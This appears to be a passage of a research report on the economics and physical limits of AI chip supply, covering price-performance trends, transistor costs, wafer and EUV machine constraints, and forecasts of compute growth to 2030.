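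The AI boom has so far provided evidence from only one product cycle, which is too little to decide between the laws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If experience lowered prices quickly, price-performance should have improved fastest during or just after the 2023 surge. Epoch AI finds that it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled in a year once Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, took over sales. This counts a little against a simple experience curve, but the timing of product launches and the shortage of H100s could explain the same pattern.

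### Would more fabs make compute cheaper?

The two laws describe the past almost equally well but lead to very different forecasts if growth in spending on AI chips speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Its most recent figure for growth in price-performance is 1.49 times a year. With capacity as the measure of cumulative output, Sahal's formula gives b = ln 1.49 / ln 3.3, or about 0.33, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21%, close to the 20% in the textbook example.

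Suppose spending grows at a steady rate S for many years. New compute and the installed stock eventually grow at the same rate, G, which is S multiplied by the growth in price-performance. Under Moore's law, price-performance growth stays at 1.49 whatever happens to spending. Under the experience curve, it is G^b, so G = S × G^b. Solving for G gives S^(1/(1−b)), or about S^1.5.

| Yearly growth in spending | Growth in compute, Moore's law | Growth in compute, experience curve |
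|---|---|---|
| 3.0 times | 4.5 times | 5.2 times |
| 2.2 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

Under the experience curve, extra fabs increase growth in compute both by making more chips and by lowering the cost of later ones. A slowdown weakens both effects. If buyers' spending grew only 20% a year, they would still get 80% more compute each year under Moore's law, but only about 30% more under the experience curve. Forecasters who expect the spending boom to end therefore have reason to doubt that prices will keep falling at today's rate.

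These numbers depend on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that higher output lowers costs, but some of the causation must run the other way, because cheaper computing attracts more buyers. That would make the fitted b too high, and a government that paid for extra fabs would get a smaller price cut than the curve implies. The second is that a unit of compute is the right measure of experience. A fab's engineers learn by processing wafers, and the number of wafers going into AI chips has grown more slowly than the compute those chips provide.

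Moore's law would probably also fail to predict costs if chip sales stopped growing. The Chip Letter describes it as a cycle in which better chips enlarge the market, and a larger market pays for the research and new machines that lead to better chips. Manufacturers and toolmakers also used its two-year timetable to coordinate their plans. On this account, costs fell steadily with time only because sales kept growing. Under either law, more fabs could also lower prices by easing a shortage, but this reduces the seller's margin and can happen only once.

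### The cost of a transistor since 28 nm

Many in the industry say cheap shrinking ended with the 28 nm node, which TSMC brought into volume production in late 2011. That agrees with Stanford's finding that the cost per transistor levelled off around 2012. After 28 nm, the lithography machines of the time could no longer print the finest patterns in one exposure, so manufacturers had to split a layer's pattern between two or more masks and repeat much of the work for each. They also moved to transistors with a raised fin, which need more steps to make. EUV machines later reduced the number of exposures, but they were expensive.

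Estimates in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, suggest that costs kept falling for longer than that, but by less each time. The values below are relative to 12 nm.

| Node | Wafer price | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

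The cost per transistor falls 38% from 12 nm to 7 nm, 16% from 7 nm to 5 nm, and only 4% from 5 nm to 3 nm. However, the columns are not quite consistent. Multiplying the wafer price at 3 nm by the area gives 0.37, well below the 0.50 in the last column. This may be because real chips contain memory cells and wiring that shrink less than the best logic transistors. Calculated from wafer price and area, the cost still fell about 20% from 5 nm to 3 nm.

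Bajarin is more pessimistic, and estimates that the cost per transistor on a large AI chip roughly doubles between 5 nm and A16. The sources agree that the decline in cost per transistor has slowed since the early 2010s, but disagree about whether costs have since fallen, levelled off or risen. It is therefore safer to say that the decline slowed after 28 nm than that it stopped there.

This has little effect on AI buyers because silicon is a small part of what they pay. If the cost per transistor doubled, the price of a single-die accelerator would need to rise by little more than 1% to cover it. Manufacturing cost therefore can't explain most of the recent changes in the price of AI compute.

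### What a dollar buys

The earlier worked example used a long-run growth rate for compute per dollar of 30% a year, the same rate that Rahman (2024) reported for Epoch AI in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Epoch AI's newer estimate, which covers 2023 to 2025, is 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Over five years, compute per dollar would grow by a factor of 3.7 at the 30% rate and 7.3 at the 49% rate.

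Epoch AI calculates the newer figure by dividing the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell more count for more. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, less than the fitted trend, because the improvement was uneven. Computing power per dollar rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025.

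Spending on the chips in the data rose about 63% between 2024 and 2025. Better price-performance added more to that year's growth in compute than the extra spending did. If Blackwell had been a year late, the same spending would have bought far less compute.

Training runs provide another cross-check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Training compute per dollar has therefore grown by about 43% a year. That is closer to the new estimate than to the old one, though it also depends on how efficiently developers use their chips.

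Computing power per dollar depends heavily on which price is used. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much computing power as one spent on an H100, while a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as much. Much of the TPU's advantage comes from the prices used. Google didn't sell the chip, so Epoch AI used what Google paid its suppliers, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. This difference doesn't seem to inflate the trend, since computing power per dollar for the A100, H100, GB200 and GB300 alone grew about 46% a year between the first and last quarters.

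### Where the gain came from

Comparing the P100 with the GB300 lets us roughly break down the gain. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the rest follow from Nvidia's specifications.

| | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in 2025 dollars | | | 5.5 |
| Computing power | | | About 200 |
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 208 billion | 14 |
| Memory capacity | 16 GB | 288 GB | 18 |
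| Memory bandwidth | 0.73 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 11 |

From the P100 to the GB300, the number of transistors rose 14-fold. A factor of about 2.6 comes from more silicon, because the GB300 has two very large dies and the P100 has one medium-sized die. The remaining factor of five comes from smaller transistors. Computing power rose 200-fold, and the additional factor of 15 comes mainly from chip design. The P100 was largely a graphics processor, whereas the GB300 devotes much of its area to circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. On a logarithmic scale, design and somewhat faster clocks account for half of the gain in computing power, smaller transistors for 30% and extra silicon for about 20%.

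This figure leaves out the further gain from lower-precision arithmetic. A number stored in 8 bits is less exact than one stored in 16, but the circuit that multiplies it is smaller and the chip has half as much data to move. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. A developer who can move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers gets up to four times as many operations on top of the 200-fold gain. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) counts only 32-bit operations, which AI developers now seldom use for most of their training, so it understates how much computation they get per dollar.

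Chip designers can't repeat this gain many times. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Rounding errors also make very short numbers harder to use in training than in running a finished model. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that performance at a fixed 16 bits grew 36% a year. He credited this growth to more transistors, better manufacturing and specialised design, with new number formats adding further gains.

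Memory has improved much less than arithmetic. The GB300 moves data 11 times as fast as the P100 for 5.5 times the price, so memory bandwidth per dollar only doubled in nine years. *Defying Moore* uses a simple model to show why this matters. It divides a program's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays, then divides each part by its own speed-up. For a large language model the shares are about 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving a chip from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster and cuts the delays by a factor of about 2.6, but does nothing for memory bandwidth, so the new running time is:

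0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6 = 0.34

The chip is only 2.9 times faster overall, although a traditional reading of Moore's law would suggest eight times. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no delays, the 26% would remain and limit the gain to 3.8 times. In a test, the model predicted that Nvidia's A100 would run BERT, an early language model, 2.3 times faster than its predecessor, the V100, and the measured result was 2.1 times. In practice, memory makers do improve bandwidth between generations, but through new HBM, which is made in different factories.

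### Compute per wafer

Performance per dollar can rise without easing the limit on fab capacity. Nvidia makes both the H100 and the Blackwell chips on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, so smaller transistors contributed almost nothing to the jump in 2025. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but it has two dies, each about as large as the H100's single die. Compute per unit of silicon therefore rose only about 25%.

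Epoch AI finds that the GB200 gives 76% more computing power per dollar than the H100. Part of that gain came from pricing, since buyers paid about 1.4 times as much for twice the silicon. Nvidia could offer this price because the extra die cost it only hundreds of dollars. If wafers are scarce, a chip designer has less reason to offer such a discount, and the price of compute can rise, as prices did for rented accelerators and for memory in 2026.

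A forecast of compute limited by fab capacity should therefore use compute per wafer rather than compute per dollar. The 25% gain took about two years, which is 12% a year. At that pace, increasing new compute 2.5 times a year would take about 2.2 times as many wafers each year as the year before. A generation that moves to a smaller node should bring a larger gain, and developers who can use 4-bit numbers gain more from the GB300. But a trend line of 49% a year greatly overstates how much the last generation change reduced the need for factory capacity.

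### How much smaller can transistors get?

Node names make the end of shrinking look closer than it is, because they stopped matching real dimensions about two decades ago. On a 5 nm chip, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nm apart and the finest wires are 36 nm apart, according to The Chip Letter. An actual length of one nanometer is barely the width of five silicon atoms, which would leave almost no room for a transistor.

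Shrinking transistors still causes physical problems. A transistor is a switch, but when its channel is very short, some current leaks through even when it is off. Electrons can also pass through the insulation around the gate if it is only a few atoms thick. Until around 2006, engineers could lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so a chip with twice as many transistors used about the same power. Leakage ended this pattern, called Dennard scaling. According to *Defying Moore*, a transistor uses the same power at 3 nm as at 5 nm, but 57% more transistors fit into the same area. If they all switch as often as before, the chip produces 57% more heat per square millimeter.

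Memory faces a different limit. Each cell in an HBM chip stores a bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which needs enough surface area to hold the charge reliably. Manufacturers have maintained that area by making capacitors taller and thinner, which gets harder with each generation.

Engineers can keep shrinking transistors for a while in several ways. They can wrap the gate all the way around thin sheets of silicon, which reduces leakage, and move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front. Newer EUV machines print finer patterns and reportedly cost $275 million each. The industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems has projected that ordinary shrinking will last until about 2028 and that manufacturers will then add transistors mainly by stacking them in layers.

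Stacking could continue for a long time, as HBM already shows for memory. Stacking processors is harder because heat from the middle layers has to escape through the others. Stacking also does little to reduce cost, since two stacked dies use as much wafer as two side by side, and a bad joint can ruin both. If shrinking ended and manufacturers relied on stacking alone, twice the compute would take about twice the wafers and fab capacity. The physical limit would then affect AI developers mainly by raising the amount they pay for factories.

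The other response is more specialised chip design, which needs no new fab. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake recounts a 2018 lecture in which the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson argued that specialised design would take over from shrinking transistors. Annual growth in the speed of ordinary processors had fallen from 52% in the 1980s to 3%, but Google's first TPU ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor, with 80 times the energy efficiency.

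Some of that gain is available only once, since a designer can't remove the same unneeded circuits again. *Defying Moore* nevertheless finds that further gains are possible. In modelling and simulation, its design for a 12 nm chip, called Galileo, outperforms the 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100 on AI tasks. If that held in production, many older fabs could make competitive accelerators, although Nvidia has since replaced both chips used in the comparison.

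### Capacity for running AI agents

Counting operations per second can also understate progress. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Li compared two measures of the same stock of chips. Their raw computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold.

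The second figure uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. All three affect how fast a language model can produce text. For each new word or part of a word, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 100 GB, so a chip that moves 8 TB a second can read it at most 80 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. The operator can serve many users with each reading, but every user's task also has its own stored record of what the model has already processed. Agents' records are long. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, they fill up the HBM, and operators have to move them efficiently between chips and to slower kinds of memory.

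A forecaster who counted only 8-bit operations would therefore have estimated the year's growth in agent capacity at little more than half its true size. If both rates continued for three years, raw compute would grow 18-fold and agent capacity 97-fold. That is unlikely, because agent capacity's faster growth depends on memory and communication improving more quickly than arithmetic. Once those no longer limit the chips, arithmetic will again be the bottleneck, and agent capacity can then grow no faster than arithmetic does.

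The finding applies less directly to training. When a model trains on existing text, the chips process many words in parallel each time they read the parameters, so arithmetic matters more. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, is closer to running agents because the model generates its own attempts. The more of a training run a developer devotes to reinforcement learning, the more the run's size will depend on the supply of memory and packaging, in addition to processor wafers.

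## Forecasts of how many AI chips can be made

From the H100 to Blackwell, computing power per unit of silicon rose only about 12% a year, so most future growth in AI compute will have to come from making more chips. Forecasters have tried to estimate how many the industry can make from the supply of whatever they expect to run short: packaging lines and memory, wafers, trained staff, or the machines that print the circuits. Their limits differ widely, and some are too high to constrain production this decade.

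### Packaging and memory

In August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros), or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, with 80% confidence intervals.

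| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over many US data centers | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI assumed that production of accelerator dies would grow between 30% and 100% a year. It based this range on the supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the two inputs that were scarce at the time. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity during 2024, from about 14,500 wafers a month to about 34,000, and planned to expand it by 60% a year until 2026. Forecasts for HBM growth were 45% to 60% a year. Epoch AI also assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year, and added up all the chips the industry would make by 2030.

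A single training run could use only part of that stock. Google had the most AI chips at the start of 2024, with about a third of the world's total. Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would put 80% of its chips into training, which gives the largest run about 26% of the world's stock. Epoch AI's estimate for one run was 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents, with a central value of 100 million, enough for about 9e29 FLOP. Dividing 100 million by 26% implies a world stock of roughly 385 million.

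Wafer supply hardly affected the forecast. Epoch AI calculated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would take about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity, assuming 28 good dies per wafer. With 48 good dies per wafer, as in the earlier example of an 80% yield, they would take under 3%.

Packaging and memory capacity limit how many AI chips can be made. Manufacturers know how to build more production lines and buyers will pay for them, but building them takes time. Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its overall estimate of 2e29 FLOP for a training run is in the middle of the range that power would allow, on a logarithmic scale. Its central estimate of chip supply would allow a run 4.5 times as large.

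### From chips to FLOP

The conversion from chips to training compute is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can do about 2e15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed 40% utilisation, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Six months is about 1.58e7 seconds, so 100 million chips would provide:

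1e8 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 1.58e7 ≈ 1.3e30 FLOP

This is about 40% more than Epoch AI's 9e29, probably because of a difference in training time. The study's simpler calculations use six months, but its full model samples run lengths from a range of two to nine months. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 4.2 months, which gives 8.9e29.

A developer needs far fewer chips if it trains for longer. A run of 2e29 FLOP takes 16 million H100-equivalents for six months, or about 30 million for three months, which Epoch AI expected to cost around $200 billion. Training with 16-bit numbers would halve each chip's speed, so developers would need twice as many chips.

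The range from Epoch AI's model is probably too wide, because the model assumes that training runs will be longer when chip production grows faster. Epoch AI's stated reason is that developers will train for longer if chips are scarce, which implies the opposite. If the model assumed longer runs when production grows more slowly, the longer runs would partly make up for low production, and the range would be narrower.

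### How the growth assumptions have fared

If die production grows 30% to 100% a year and each year's chips are 44% faster, new compute grows 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. That range has held up well so far, with measured sales growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts growth in the total installed capacity of leading AI chips at 2.3 times a year. It projects that the largest training run in 2030 will use about 1e29 FLOP and concludes that chip production is not clearly an obstacle to a run of that size.

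But the forecast may have been right partly by luck. Epoch AI's model increases the number of dies and also applies the full gain in speed per chip to each one, so it counts silicon such as Blackwell's second die twice. If compute per die improved only 12% a year, new compute in 2030, after six years of growth, would be about 4.5 times lower than the model's assumptions imply. The measured growth of 2.5 times a year would then mean that die production has been growing about 2.2 times a year, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to a 3 nm process and should get more out of each die. Even so, the industry seems to have expanded packaging and memory faster than it planned in 2024.

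The 2024 study's other important assumption was the share of the world's chips that goes into one training run. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is running, a tenth of what the 2024 study assumed. The 2024 figure is better read as the largest run a determined company could manage than as a prediction.

This gap lets the largest training run grow faster than the installed stock of chips for a few years. If training runs grow by a factor of four to five a year and the stock by a factor of 2.3, the largest run's share of the stock rises by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 a year. It would go from 2.5% to 26% in three to four years, or by about 2028 or 2029. After that, the largest run could grow faster than the stock only if it lasted longer or if one company gained an even larger share of the chips.

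The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on advanced AI, also concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided investment continues. This only weakly supports Epoch AI's conclusion, because the review seems to rely on the same estimates. For example, it gives the same 10% to 40% range for the share of the world's AI chips that a single company owns.

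### Wafers

If manufacturers build enough packaging and memory lines, leading-edge wafers could be the next input to run short. AI companies can get more of them by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, or by waiting for new fabs.

The first source looked almost unlimited a few years ago. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, estimated that the world made about 2 million wafers a year at 5 nm in 2022 and that Nvidia used perhaps 0.5% of them. In theory, Nvidia could grow about 100-fold without any new fabs. The forecast called revenue growth of 50% a year "blistering" and calculated that, at that rate, Nvidia would need 50 million wafers a year by 2042.

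By 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips were using about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that AI used much of this reserve in three years. If AI chips took every remaining wafer, their share could grow only about eightfold from 12%.

New fabs add capacity much more slowly. The 2024 study found that TSMC's capital expenditure grew 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its wafer capacity grew 8%. If the same ratio holds, capital expenditure growing 50% a year would raise capacity by about 27% a year. TSMC's latest budget for 2026 is about 50% above its 2025 spending. But 27% is far below the 2.2-fold yearly growth in wafers that AI chips would need if compute per wafer keeps improving only 12% a year.

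The ratio between spending and capacity is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from a decade in which TSMC spent heavily on new and more expensive nodes, and a company that copied existing fabs might get more wafers for its money. Existing fab capacity limits the supply of wafers in any one year, but over five or more years the limit becomes economic and depends on investment in new fabs.

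### Trained people

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) finds that the bottleneck on chip manufacturing over the next decade is a shortage of skilled people. It concludes that this shortage makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will bring cumulative compute above 1e36 FLOP by 2034, though it considers a large expansion from current levels plausible.

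An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 2.5e22 FLOP a year, so it would take 40 trillion H100s to reach the limit of 1e36 FLOP in a year. If the world has 385 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, as Epoch AI's central estimate implies, and the stock then grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, all the chips together would have done about 3e32 FLOP by the end of 2034, roughly 1/3,000 of the limit.

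To reach 1e36 by then, the world's stock would have to grow almost fivefold every year from 2024 to 2034. Training runs have grown at about that rate, but only by using a larger share of the stock each year. On this reading, the finding rules out scenarios in which the total supply of chips grows as fast as training runs have. It gives no reason to doubt the slower growth that other forecasts predict.

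An example with invented numbers shows how hiring and training can limit growth. Suppose a company has 10,000 experienced engineers, 5% of whom leave each year, and a newcomer needs three years of supervised work to become fully useful. If a third of the engineers can each supervise one newcomer, the company gains about 3,300 engineers in three years and loses about 1,400, so its experienced workforce grows 6% a year. Even if every engineer supervised someone, which would leave them less time to run the fabs, growth would reach only about 23% a year. A company can hire experienced engineers from another by paying more, but that doesn't add to the industry's supply of them.

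Experience matters because a degree does not teach someone to run a particular production line. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that fabs depend on engineers and scientists, experienced technicians who maintain the machines and facilities, and production workers. It finds that the bottleneck is often job-specific skill rather than formal education alone. Rapidus had difficulty making working SRAM even after it had bought the right machines, which also suggests that job-specific skill is a bottleneck.

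Pay and benefits for production staff are only about 15% of TSMC's production cost, which might suggest that people can't be much of a bottleneck. But a low share of cost doesn't mean that a fab can do without them. Suppose a company has ten times as many machines as before but only twice as many staff. If each machine needs a fixed number of people, output merely doubles. If machines can replace people smoothly, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula that economists often use, output rises almost eightfold:

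2^0.15 × 10^0.85 ≈ 7.9

The truth is probably somewhere between these two results, and where it lies is the most uncertain part of any forecast based on staff.

The supply of trained people limits chip production, but for some jobs money can ease that limit fairly quickly. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who develops AI systems at a Samsung fab in the United States, argues that technicians are not a serious bottleneck. It cites a projection that 39% of technician jobs at chip factories may be unfilled by 2030, but notes that entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks and a full qualification takes two years. Process engineers could still be a bottleneck, because they learn much of what they know by bringing several generations of fabs into production.

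### EUV machines

Each leading-edge wafer goes through ASML's EUV machines many times. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, argued in a podcast interview in March 2026 that these machines would be the tightest limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029.

Patel counts the machines needed to make the chips for one gigawatt of data center capacity. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, a gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, which makes 1.1 million, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time:

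75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. By his count, fabs already had 250 to 300 machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, bringing the total to about 700 in 2030. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could supply 700 / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year.

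This limit of 200 gigawatts a year is about four times the 52 gigawatts a year that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add by 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the power needed for an H100 at 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, and found that efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.28 a year. After four years at that rate, a gigawatt would run about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and a year's supply of 200 gigawatts would run more than 300 million. That is nearly as many as Epoch AI's central estimate implies for the entire world stock in 2030. EUV machines are therefore very unlikely to prevent a training run of 2e29 FLOP.

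They could still end the current rate of growth. The table below tests Patel's dates with a rough calculation. It assumes that AI chips took up 12% of the machines' time in 2025, the same as their share of advanced logic, and that AI needs 2.2 times as many wafers each year as the year before. The last three columns show AI wafer output relative to 2025.

| Year | EUV machines at year end | Limit if AI takes every machine | Limit if other chips keep half | Output needed |
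|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 275 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 345 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 2027 | 425 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 2028 | 515 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| 2029 | 610 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 23.4 |
| 2030 | 710 | 21.5 | 10.8 | 51.5 |

The machines run short in 2028 if other chips keep half of them, and in 2029 if AI takes them all. Both assumptions are crude, but the result agrees with Patel. After that, unless the machines also got faster, wafer output for AI could grow only as fast as the number of machines, which grows about 16% a year by 2030.

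Difficulty in making the parts, rather than price, limits the number of machines. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $50 billion and that the 3.5 machines needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion, so AI companies could pay several times as much for them. Each machine has about 18 extremely precise mirrors, mainly from the German company Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people make them. More than 10,000 companies supply parts directly or indirectly. Many have lived through several booms and busts and don't believe AI companies' forecasts, so they expand less than their customers ask.

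EUV machines thus limit capacity for economic reasons. Zeiss could train more people and build more workshops, but it would have to start years before ASML needed the mirrors.

For his figure of 200 gigawatts, Patel also assumes there will be enough fabs to house the machines. That much compute would require about 12 million logic wafers a year, or 1 million a month, which is the output of 20 fabs that each make 50,000 a month. Bajarin estimates that a 2 nm fab costs $28 to $30 billion, so 20 would cost $560 to $600 billion, not counting memory fabs. A 3 nm fab should be somewhat cheaper, and some of this capacity already exists. Even so, the total is large enough that a shortage of investment could limit chip production before a shortage of ASML's machines does.

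### More machines and faster ones

Fab owners currently want more machines than ASML can make. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 for the year. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year. Patel had expected output to reach that level only around the end of the decade. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language account of ASML's call with investors, adds that the 65 machines are an increase of more than 45% on 2025. If ASML carries out both expansions, its output would grow about 2.5-fold from 2025 to 2028.

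By October, ASML expected even its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and was looking into expanding further (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Customers were eager to place orders for as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). Orders that far ahead should make it easier for suppliers to justify new workshops.

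ASML's own forecasts have been a poor guide to its sales. In October 2025, it said only that it did not expect sales in 2026 to be lower than in 2025 (results reproduced in James Sharp's *ASML*, 2025). Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 56% higher than a year earlier. A forecaster who treats a supplier's current plan as the most it can produce will probably set the limit too low.

However, faster production takes years to have much effect on the total number of machines. If ASML reaches 110 machines a year in 2028 and stays there, fabs will have about 755 in 2030, compared with Patel's 700. If ASML's output keeps growing 30% a year until 2030, fabs will have about 865, enough for roughly 250 gigawatts a year.

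Faster machines could matter more, because ASML can also upgrade some of those already in fabs. Patel left speed gains out of the calculation for simplicity, but noted that ASML has greatly increased how many wafers its machines can process and is raising the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Brighter light shortens each exposure, though the machine still needs time to move the wafer. If the average machine in 2030 handled 110 wafers an hour instead of 75, a gigawatt would require 2.3 machines, and 700 machines could supply about 300 gigawatts a year. More complex chips may need more exposures per wafer, which would cancel part of the gain.

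A fleet of 865 machines, each processing 110 wafers an hour, could supply enough chips for about 375 gigawatts a year, almost twice Patel's figure. But when the need for wafers grows 2.2-fold a year, doubling the limit delays the shortage by less than a year. The reply to Patel is right that the limit can rise, but if AI compute keeps growing at its recent rate beyond the end of the decade, ASML would have to expand far faster than it now plans to keep up.

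### If AI did the engineering

All these forecasts assume that people will design, build and run the factories. If AI could do much of this work, it might speed up production of its own chips, and more chips would allow more capable AI.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates how large this effect would be. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The Samsung engineer starts from an industry projection that capacity at 7 nm and below will grow 14% a year, and thinks AGI would raise this growth rate by 20% to 30% over the next two to three years, to between 16.8% and 18.2% a year. After three years, the world would have only about 8% to 11% more leading-edge capacity than without AGI.

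The estimate is low because AI would speed up thinking but not the physical processes that engineers have to wait for. A wafer can take months to go through a fab, so engineers who change a step may wait months to see whether yield improves. They can't simulate the result because thousands of steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands, and some defects appear only at high volume. New machines need weeks or months of testing, and concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. The engineer expects better planning to save three to six months on a fab that takes 18 to 38 months to build.

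Some of these delays are physical limits in the sense that nature sets how long a reaction takes. They are limits on speed, however, and not on the number of factories that companies can build at the same time. The machines are the larger obstacle in the essay's account, and they are a capacity limit. (The essay gives ASML's output as 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The second is right. ASML sells about 65 to 85 new lithography machines of all kinds each quarter.)

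The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in the list of bottlenecks but calls the 20% to 30% estimate "ultimately a guess". There are several reasons to think the estimate is too low, one of which is that yields could improve. Raising a poor process's yield from 70% to 90% would give 29% more chips from the same fab, which is more than the whole gain in the estimate after three years. Fabs with mature processes have less to gain, and any fab can make this improvement only once.

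The estimate also leaves out chip design, which accounted for about half of the gain in computing power between Nvidia's P100 and GB300. Existing fabs can make a better design, but it still needs testing and a gradual start to production. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* studies how much companies could shorten this process, because its length determines how quickly extra compute can help produce better chips.

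Investment would probably change too. Epoch AI noted in a 2024 study that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace many of them would justify spending trillions of dollars on fabs and lithography machines. ASML's suppliers would then have much less reason to doubt that demand would last. The engineer's estimate covers too short a period for such spending to have much effect, so it is little help in predicting what might happen over ten years.

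The essay is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Negele and colleagues that a shortage of skilled people holds back manufacturing. If they are right, AI that can do the work of process engineers would relieve that shortage, and growth could speed up by much more than 30%. The shortage matters less today, but AI will also help less, if the engineer is right that machines and physical testing are the real limits.

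The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML raise production from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Without AGI, ASML is considering an increase to about 110 over the same period.

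## What has limited AI chip supply in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, AI chip designers used nearly all of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about an eighth of its advanced processor wafers. By October 2026, wafers were scarce too, and so were the machines that fab owners need to make more of them. Even so, sales of AI computing power kept growing about 2.5-fold a year.

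### Who used what in 2025

The most detailed evidence for 2025 is a March 2026 study by Epoch AI. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of processor dies made at 3 to 5 nm. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

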